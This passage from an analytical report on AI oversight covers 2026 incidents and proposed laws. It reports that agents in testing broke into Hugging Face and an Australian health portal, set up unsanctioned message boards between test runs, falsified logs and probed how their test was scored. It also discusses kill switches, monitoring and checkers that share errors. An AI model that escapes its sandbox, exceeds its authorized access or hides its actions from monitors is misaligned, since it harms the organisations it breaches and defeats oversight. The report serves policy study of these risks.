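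| X's check marks, advertisements and data | Under 4 months | Nearly 2 years | At least 60 working days | X has challenged the fine |
| Grok's images | About a week | About 2 weeks | Within days, incompletely | Formal EU case since January 2026 |

Over-the-air updates shorten only the last stage, the repair. Even if Tesla had needed a year to fix its cars at dealerships, the repairs would have taken less than half as long as NHTSA's investigation. Waymo gained more from updates because it decided quickly. Unlike most regulators, it owned the cars, employed the engineers and could study the recordings without asking permission.

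Mandatory reporting helps regulators notice failures sooner, but only the kinds that the rule names. A regulator could add school-bus violations to the rule, but it can't list every possible failure, and a longer list means more reports to read. NHTSA therefore still needs journalists and schools to report other failures.

How quickly regulators decide seems to depend most on whether they can halt a system before proof is complete. The clearest comparison is Waymo, which faced two regulators over repeated failures in November 2026. The DMV took its cars off California's freeways five days after the latest incident. NHTSA opened a query about its cars' behavior around school buses eight months after what Waymo says was the last citation. The comparison is imperfect because a car in a work zone was an immediate danger, while Waymo says it had already improved its behavior around buses. NHTSA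 also had no permit to withdraw, because it never issued one.

Visible harm puts pressure on whoever has the power to act. Grok's pictures appeared in public and showed the victims' faces. A rejected job applicant sees only her own rejection email and can't tell whether the software rejected other people like her. But visibility wasn't enough in X's older case, because a misleading check mark is a minor nuisance to most people and the Commission was in no hurry.

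These times cover only failures that somebody eventually noticed. The hiring audit gives a rare indication of how many others may be missed: the city had found at most one in 17 of the potential violations at companies it had already examined. Car regulators are better informed, but Tesla generally receives automatic crash data only when an airbag or similar device goes off, which happens in about 18% of the crashes that American police record. NHTSA's investigators found Autopilot crashes that were missing from Tesla's data.

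## How soon failures of general-purpose AI were noticed, and what authorities could do

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into other organizations' computers. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, shut its intruders out within about two days. The Australian government did not learn that an agent had entered one of its health websites until OpenAI told it 83 days later. Most governments could learn of these incidents only from the companies or the press.

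### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in training or taking cybersecurity tests at OpenAI between May and July. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published a brief about the case on September 21. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of the brief, nobody directed the agents' individual steps, and they exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. OpenAI rebuilt the service they were using and wiped their message board, but the agents set up a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. The engineers saw the unauthorized traffic in May but may have taken it for a fault in one service.

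The agents reached the systems that run Hugging Face's live service on Saturday, July 11, and the company cut them off on July 13. On July 16 it disclosed the attack and said it had told law enforcement, but it still did not know whose agents they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. OpenAI mainly blames a research model it had built for internal use and was running with reduced safeguards.

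Hugging Face could stop the attack without knowing who was behind it, because the agents were on its own machines. Reconstructing what they had done was harder. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events. At one minute per event, reviewing them would take one person about seven working weeks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

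OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Better monitoring would help with signs that nobody saw, but if somebody saw a sign and ignored it, the failure is closer to Credit Suisse's.

### The Australian health portal

Early on June 19, Australian time, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it entered a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the response through almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, which the government released in November.

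OpenAI discovered the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and had recorded it by August 12. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on September 10. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its website the day after it began testing. Comparing the two is slightly unfair because OpenAI also had to establish what its agent had done, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

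OpenAI sent the email to an address where the public reports security problems. Agency staff found it about 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, started testing on Monday, and took the site offline on Tuesday, September 15. The weakness stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it. The first 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent the email, though the agency's own monitoring had also missed the breach. The agent seems to have left quickly, so the delay mattered mainly because somebody else could have used the same weakness.

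The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. The agency had rated its impact as low, which was fair judging only by the data taken. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names but, according to OpenAI, no patient records. An aviation regulator, however, would have treated the incident as a near miss rather than a minor data leak, as the rating does.

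Officials also worried about publicity. On September 18 a member of the responsible minister's staff noticed that OpenAI had promised to disclose some incidents within six business days and others within 12. The agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to announce anything without mutual agreement. The government itself announced the breach on September 24.

### Cases that turned up only when somebody looked

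OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to scan about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' live systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic announced the first three on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Some of these failures had therefore gone unnoticed for about three months, but Anthropic found them within days of starting to look.

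Four cases in 141,000 is about one in 35,000. A person reading 50 randomly chosen transcripts a week would need, on average, more than 13 years to find one. Software can search every transcript, but only for patterns that somebody has thought of.

| Case | Start | Who noticed | Time to notice | Time until authorities or the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face | 2 days | 3 more days at most |
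| OpenAI's part in the attack | First signs in May | OpenAI | About 2 months | A few days at most after OpenAI traced the attack |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | At least 29 more days |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Anthropic | About 3 months for the earliest | Within 9 days of starting to look |

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, also named Google DeepMind, Meta and some independent evaluators in connection with incidents. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she says that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, companies would fail to report some incidents even under a strict duty to do so.

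### When companies stopped themselves

OpenAI says that on July 20 it traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. On August 18 it said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

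OpenAI reacted faster the next time. On September 20, another of its agents in training contacted an outside service without permission. The company stopped that training run and by September 25 had announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope during tests.

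Five days is quicker than almost any regulator has managed. The pauses also count as self-correction in the ordinary sense, since a company is an institution and OpenAI was correcting its own mistake. Whether outsiders should rely on them is another matter. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company's public account of its controls should contain four things:

- the name of the person who decides
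- the date from which the arrangement applies
- a number that somebody else can measure
- a stop that the company has used, or has tested while outsiders watched

OpenAI has now stopped training, whereas FINMA did not use its strongest power. But OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company itself decides when they are good enough. Knight Capital was also confident in its controls, and they failed. At least one of OpenAI's earlier restarts came too soon, because its agents set up a second message board soon after the company restarted its evaluations.

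No authority had ordered the pauses, and none had clear power to prolong them. The pauses are good evidence that a company can act quickly after a public embarrassment, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if only its own staff knew of the problem, or if a rival were about to release a better model.

### What the law allowed

Authorities had few legal powers over these incidents when they happened, though more laws were on the way.

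| Applies from | Law | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | California's SB 53 | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| August 2, 2026 | EU AI Act, enforcement for general-purpose AI | The European Commission can demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines |
| December 2, 2026 | EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
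| January 1, 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Developers report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| December 2, 2027 | EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight |
| August 2, 2028 | The same EU duties for AI in products such as medical devices | As above |

#### Europe

When the agents entered Hugging Face, the AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to assess risks and report serious incidents. But the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2, about three weeks later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

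The Commission started with its mildest power, formal requests for information, which its AI Office first sent in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to August 24, and *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) to August 29. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

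On November 6, almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that her staff lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The case against X took nearly two years from the opening of formal proceedings to a fine. At that pace, a decision on the agents would come around the end of 2028, when hardly anyone is likely to be using the models involved.

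The companies may also argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and some lawyers think the exemption covers testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply while a model is in testing, but do apply if it gets out and affects the European market. On that reading, the Commission could act only after a model had escaped, which would be too late if the harm were irreversible. To get around this, Bloomberg's sources suggest treating an escape as evidence that the company assessed its risks badly during internal research.

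The EU has meanwhile postponed the rules that would matter most to the benefits agency. The duties for high-risk uses of AI were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU delayed them by 16 months for public benefits because the technical standards that companies need to comply weren't ready. Even then, the law might not cover the payslip rule, because it does not count software as AI if the software only carries out rules that people wrote.

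Lawmakers moved faster on sexual images. The ban described in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) took effect about 11 months after Grok began undressing people in photographs. That is quick for legislation, which suggests that visible harm speeds up parliaments as well as regulators. But the main restrictions on Grok had come within three weeks, so the law mainly protects future victims.

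#### The United States and Britain

California's deadline of 15 days is about half the time that OpenAI took to tell Australia (29 days), but most of the law's definitions of a critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the Medicare case involved none of these. The agents that falsified their logs in July come closer to qualifying, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether it does, much as New York employers decide for themselves whether the city's hiring law covers their software.

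New York's deadline is shorter, but its law wasn't in force during any of these incidents. Illinois also has a law on frontier AI. Virkkunen told ECO that several American states were already investigating.

The British and American national governments relied on cooperation. Their testing bodies examine models by agreement with the companies, so they can't demand records of internal tests. On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press described it as voluntary. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the President's displeasure. That might deter a company, but Hugging Face and Australia can't enforce the accord.

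#### Australia

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament in October that they could choose whether to tell the government about such breaches, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so (CNA, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). It remains unclear whether the agent's access broke any Australian law (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*).

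On November 10, two months after OpenAI's email, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. He promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that could evaluate models and impose penalties, with a bill to follow in 2027. The government responded much faster than it had to Robodebt. This failure was also easier for the government to admit, because most of the blame fell on a foreign company.

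The published text is weaker than the announcement. It recommends that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The review also suggested options for a new offense of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system.

Albanese said in September that the investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government did not publish the findings, so outsiders can't check whether it has corrected its own part of the failure. The company behind the next agent may not alert the government to a breach.

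### Why tests of AI fall behind

Ideally, governments would learn what a model can do before it causes an incident. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these frameworks, companies typically promise stronger safeguards once a model shows a dangerous capability, so the frameworks depend on tests that can detect the capability.

AI tests quickly become saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that people can solve without training. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another that let it use OpenAI's tools for managing its memory.

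In principle, METR's method has no fixed ceiling. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. But METR said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. For example, if a test had only five tasks that long and a model completed four, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

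Adding longer tasks buys surprisingly little time. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every *d* months, a test remains useful for about

d × log₂(M ÷ H)

months, where M is the longest task it can measure reliably and H is the length that models can handle now. Suppose d is four months, M is 16 hours and H is two hours. The test lasts 12 months. If METR doubles M to 32 hours, the test lasts 16 months, only four months longer. Yet each of the new tasks takes an expert most of a working week, and METR needs several experts to get a reliable time. The cost of testing therefore grows as fast as the models' abilities do, unless somebody finds a cheaper method.

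Better measurements of capability might not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills when the agents used those skills on Hugging Face. It needed to treat the evaluation itself as dangerous before it knew how skilled the models were.

### Whether the warnings came in time

These incidents were arguably early warnings that worked. Nobody is known to have been hurt. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, both companies paused some of their work, and Australia began writing a law. Australia started its reforms after losing some health statistics and a list of file names, whereas NASA's reporting system for pilots came only after a fatal crash.

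But the damage was small largely because of what the agents happened to be trying to do. One was looking for figures on medical spending, and METR concluded that the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the UN panel found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

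The agent entered the Medicare site within about an hour, and the attack on Hugging Face's live systems took a weekend. Services Australia needed five days to take its site offline after someone told it about the weakness. If the agents in either case had tried to destroy data, only Hugging Face would have had much chance of limiting the loss.

The incidents are probably best seen as warnings that people noticed late and then took seriously. They don't show that institutions can keep pace with a more harmful agent, because none of the official responses stopped an attack in progress. The new laws in California and New York would also leave the same gap. They require a developer to inform state officials, so a company could meet either deadline without telling the foreign government whose website its agent had entered.

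## Whether oversight can be made faster

No law required OpenAI to tell Australia that an agent had entered the country's Medicare site, and the company waited 29 days after recording the incident to do so. By the end of 2026, American politicians had proposed reporting deadlines, permanent outside inspectors and official powers to shut down a model, each of which would shorten a different part of the time it takes to correct a failure.

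Two of these proposals go into the most detail about stopping a model. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress on July 23. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down a dangerous system.

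The other is *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an expert report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar switch. The report took two months, and it has no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office.

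### Noticing sooner

California law now usually gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The expert report would cut that to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach up to 54 days after it happened and told Australia on day 83. If a similar rule had applied there, Australia would have heard by day 69 with a 15-day deadline, or by day 56 with a 48-hour one. Neither deadline would have shortened the delay of up to 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

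The definition of a reportable incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. California's law sets a high threshold for what companies must report, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom wanted to add loss-of-control incidents such as the summer's hacks.

The Kill Switch Act has a bigger gap: it probably wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. Companies would have 15 days to report, but according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test, and OpenAI mainly blames a model it had not released.

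A report written within 48 hours will often be incomplete, but California's law, as published on Counsel Stack, already lets developers amend their reports later, so a short deadline doesn't require a finished investigation. The law requires the state's emergency office to review reports from developers but only permits it to review reports from the public. This is a weakness because outsiders sometimes notice a problem first, as Hugging Face did.

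#### Evaluators inside the company

The resident evaluators Amodei proposed could see a failure before the company decides whether it must report it. Bank supervision, the precedent he used, is only partly encouraging, because FINMA's many on-site reviews of Credit Suisse found problems that the bank didn't fix. Evaluators might also misread what they see, as OpenAI's own engineers did in May. They would know the systems less well than the engineers do, but they would have less reason to hope that a warning sign was harmless.

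An evaluator's independence depends heavily on who chooses and pays her. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reports. The expert report proposes that auditors be licensed by the state, and suggests that officials rather than companies might assign them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a fund to which all the companies contribute. Either arrangement would make it harder for a company to reward a lenient evaluator with more work, although the company could still offer her a job.

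These arrangements take time to build. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state's accelerated timetable calls for criteria for licensed verifiers by May 1, 2027, and key work on a registry of auditors by December 1, 2027.

#### Continuous monitoring

Software can monitor everything an AI system does, which no human evaluator can. Anthropic already monitors its own agents this way. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority on AI in retail finance, recommends that supervisors use AI themselves.

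Reed and colleagues describe a problem that such a supervisor might solve. One company develops a model, another adapts it, and a bank uses it, so none of them sees the whole system. Some faults arise only from how their technologies interact. A supervisor with data from all three could find a pattern that each would miss. She would need a legal right to the data, and her software could still overlook a failure that looks like normal business.

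### Deciding sooner

In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant favors soft law, such as guidelines and private standards, because it is easier to try out and abandon than statutes. Some of his colleagues once insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but 15 years later the United States still had no law specific to it. In contrast, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models two days after Amodei's September essay and asked for comments within six weeks.

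Marchant acknowledges that soft law often fails. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 AI soft law programs, and about two thirds had no public mechanism for enforcing their commitments. Programs worked better when somebody enforced them indirectly. For example, leading journals won't publish stem cell research that breaks agreed standards, so scientists have a strong reason to comply. Insurers could put similar pressure on AI companies by refusing to cover those that ignore a standard. But Marchant expects companies to resist guidelines that reduce their profits, and a guideline on when to withdraw a popular model would reduce them.

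#### Triggers agreed in advance

A legislature can also decide beforehand what would justify stopping a system. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the triggers in the federal bill, which include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The government could also act after an AI system's unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

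The triggers based on behavior are more useful because officials could act on them before anybody is hurt, but they are harder to apply. Everyone can see that a share index has fallen 7%, whereas the company may dispute that its model hid something. The bill also doesn't stop anything automatically, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred and consult two other officials. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that such rules move human judgment into defining and measuring the trigger rather than removing it.

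#### Default rules

Kornbluh cites the American law on hazardous waste as the precedent for her default rules, which take effect if an agency misses a deadline.

In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards that companies would have to meet before burying hazardous waste. The law split the main list of wastes into three groups with separate deadlines. If the agency missed either of the first two deadlines, companies could keep burying the waste under certain conditions. If any waste still had no standard on May 8, 1990, nobody could bury it. The agency left many wastes without standards at the earlier deadlines, but it signed the last set of rules on the final day.

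The threatened ban probably helped, because it gave the companies a reason to want the rules finished. But the agency had also had more time by then, so the ban wasn't the only cause. Haste may also have made the rules worse, since a federal court rejected parts of the final version in 1992.

A comparable AI law might forbid the release of models above a certain size until the agency had published its safety standards. This default matters because companies would gain by obstructing the agency if they could release whatever they liked after a missed deadline. Senator Mark Kelly's framework would give federal agencies six months to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each, but Kornbluh doesn't mention a default in it.

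#### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish two figures. Time to build is the period from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a predefined review. The company would also say in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next major step.

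Suppose a company has a new model ready every four months, and a review takes six. If one team does all the reviews, it finishes the first two months after the second model is ready and falls another two months behind with every generation. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but each review would still end two months after the next model was ready. To close that gap, the teams would have to work faster or the company would have to wait.

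The figures would let outsiders see that checking had fallen behind before an incident revealed it, though they wouldn't speed anything up by themselves. Companies could manipulate them, for instance by starting to time the building work late or by narrowing the review, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor to time both. Even accurate figures wouldn't show whether a quick review was done well.

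### Stopping sooner

A shutdown duty requires a company to be able to stop its own system. Under the federal bill, the duty also covers milder steps, such as blocking suspicious accounts, reducing computing power or disabling one capability. Anadolu Agency reports that the company might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the technology. This fallback could be the most valuable part of the bill, because officials hesitate to halt a system when hospitals or benefits agencies have no alternative.

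California's expert report proposes requiring large developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. A similar test could have exposed Knight Capital's disconnected trading limit before the firm lost any money.

A switch works only on systems its owner knows about. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of organizations had found unapproved AI agents running. They treat the figure as rough because a company that sells control tools paid for the survey. A switch also doesn't work on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

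#### Who could order a halt

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a plan that would let state officials order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would apply at once, though the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate and update its guidance.

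The federal bill would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the system, or about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine would be about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered. The largest developers could afford to disobey for a while, since the same fine would be only about 15% of a day's revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year.

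Rosenbacke and colleagues think an outside supervisor could hold a narrower power by contract, without waiting for a law. It could block training runs above a stated size, releases of models above a stated capability, and decisions to let agents operate outside a sealed test environment. As a precedent, New York's banks supervised one another through their clearing house before the United States had a central bank. But a veto over decisions would not by itself have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI never decided to let those agents out.

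The table compares the main proposals by stage. Kornbluh is the source for the Beyer-Jacobs bill, named after two of its House sponsors, and for Kelly's framework.

| Proposal | To notice sooner | To decide sooner | To stop sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| California expert report | Reports within 48 hours; continuous checks by licensed auditors | State safety standards | Tested shutdown; orders that apply at once |
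| AI Kill Switch Act | Reports within 15 days | Listed triggers | Working off switch; federal orders |
| Beyer-Jacobs bill | Incident reports | Government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use | No off switch mentioned |
| Kelly framework | No deadline mentioned | Hazard levels and safeguards within six months | No off switch mentioned |

None of these proposals would have developers publish how long systems take to build and check, though California's experts would require them to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also describes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban it. A cap or a ban would slow the technology, as Amodei wants, rather than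 speed up oversight.

As introduced, another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new requirements for audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping stricter state laws, but by late November she had not published new bill text.

### Whether AI can speed up the checking

AI may be able to speed up oversight as much as it speeds up development. Kornbluh reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI does more of the work. Oversight would therefore have to become about twice as fast to keep up.

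Suppose an investigation takes 100 working days, with 60 spent reading records and tracing the cause and 40 on hearings, consultation and the final decision. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the whole investigation takes 46 days. That is about 2.2 times faster, enough to keep up if the pace of development doubles once. Even if the first part took no time, the rest would still take 40 days, so the investigation could never be more than 2.5 times faster. Development has human bottlenecks too, but a company can remove many of them without denying anyone a hearing.

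Software checks best when it can calculate the right answer. A simple program could have recalculated the Robodebt debts in minutes from each person's fortnightly pay. But deciding whether an AI agent concealed its purpose takes judgment, so a person usually has to review the checking software's findings.

#### When people trust the software too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when it is wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians each examined scans of 200 knees for torn ligaments, with and without help from AI. Automation bias caused 45.5% of the mistakes they made with AI.

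Even so, the software prevented far more mistakes than it caused. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. In 1,000 diagnoses, the clinicians would make about 128 mistakes alone and 36 with AI, about 16 of them because of automation bias. Wang and colleagues also estimated that hiding the AI's answer when it was likely to mislead would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, though they didn't test this on clinicians.

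The result is less reassuring for oversight, because the overseer is there for the cases that the software gets wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists AI suggestions about breast scans, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 45%, so even they misrated most of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion.

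An agency can measure this problem in its own staff by inserting known failures into their work and counting how many they catch. Without such a test, staff may be approving whatever the software recommends without the agency knowing. The European Union's AI Act will require overseers of high-risk systems to be able to override them, but as Bauer says, a regulator can mostly see only procedures, such as whether someone was trained.

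#### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A second AI system could check the first, but it may share the same faults. Bauer models the chance that somebody establishes a failure as

θ × (1 − ξκ)

where θ is the chance with an independent checker, ξ is how far the checker and the checked system rely on the same underlying model, and κ is the share of errors that such systems have in common. Suppose an independent checker would establish 90% of failures, and 60% of errors are common. If the two systems rely on the same model entirely, the chance falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.6), or 36%. If ξ is one half, it is 63%.

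The formula assumes that shared errors go undetected, and these numbers are only illustrative. But there is some evidence that models share errors. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Bauer cites, found that when two language models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Some of the agreement may reflect tempting wrong answers that would also fool people.

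A supervisor could use a checker from a different developer, or supplement software with a random sample that people read first. Both cost more and give up some of the speed that made AI attractive, since people have to form their own view before they see the software's.

### The cost of acting too soon

Most alarms about rare disasters are false. Suppose a supervisor gets 1,000 alarms a year, of which 10 are real. A quick check confirms nine of the real ones, but it also wrongly confirms 5% of the 990 false ones, or about 50. She orders about 59 halts, and about 85% of them are mistakes. If a slower check confirms the same nine but only 0.5% of the false alarms, she orders about 14 halts, of which about five are mistakes. Whether the slower check is worth the extra time depends on how much harm a real failure could do while she checks.

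Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, has other objections to the federal bill. He tells Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use it quickly enough against a cyber intrusion, and more likely to misuse it. He also fears that companies will meet the official standard and stop competing to do better, creating a "false baseline of safety". His point about speed is persuasive for an attack that takes an hour or a weekend, but weaker for a failure that lasts for months, such as the hole in the Medicare site.

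An official with the power to act quickly may misuse it against a company for being too cautious. According to Alston Privacy, a law-firm blog, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company reportedly refused to change its safety settings, and a federal court blocked the designation. The court's intervention is a good reason to keep judicial review in any shutdown law.

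Officials also improvise when they have no suitable law. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. That may have been wise, but Congress had not decided when the government should restrict an AI model. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The two main proposals now name an official or a state and list the possible measures. The hardest question is still when to act, because people will disagree about what counts as "compelling evidence."

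Private standards raise a similar concern. Under California's plan, licensed auditors would turn the state's standards into tests. An auditor might decide how often a model can disobey an instruction and still pass, which is partly a choice about how much risk the public should bear. Legislators can't write every test, but they could require officials to approve and publish such limits.

Acting before a hearing isn't necessarily unlawful or unfair. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a surface mine immediately if it endangered the public, partly because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterward. California's plan follows much the same order, but it protects the developer better than its customers, who might lose a service they depend on without being able to argue for keeping it.

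### Which delays serve a purpose

Noticing a failure is usually the safest stage to shorten, because a false report wastes an investigator's time but doesn't switch off anybody's service. But a supervisor with access to everything could leak trade secrets or private data, and too many trivial reports could hide an important one. Companies can also safely shorten the time it takes to stop a system by rehearsing a shutdown and preparing a backup before anyone alleges a problem.

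Only some of the delay in reaching a decision is avoidable. Waiting for a contractor to find its records serves no public purpose, and a legislature can debate thresholds and defaults before a failure so that officials don't have to start that debate during one. But somebody who disputes the facts needs time to answer, and people who depend on a system need a chance to say what will happen if it stops. AI can prepare the evidence for a hearing, but it can't replace the people entitled to speak at it.

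Officials can sometimes act both quickly and fairly by suspending a system first and taking longer to decide whether it may return. Suppose the benefits agency takes 30 days to notice that its program wrongly refuses 50 claims a day, 90 days to hear the contractor's side and five days to switch the program off. By then the program has wrongly refused 6,250 claims. If the agency instead reviews a random sample, notices the problem within three days and suspends the program's refusals a day later, the number falls to 200, even if the hearing still takes 90 days.

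Suspending the program only works if caseworkers can handle the suspended claims. If they can't, a mistaken suspension could be expensive. But the contractor, which gains from every week of argument while the program runs, has the strongest reason to produce the records quickly once it stops.
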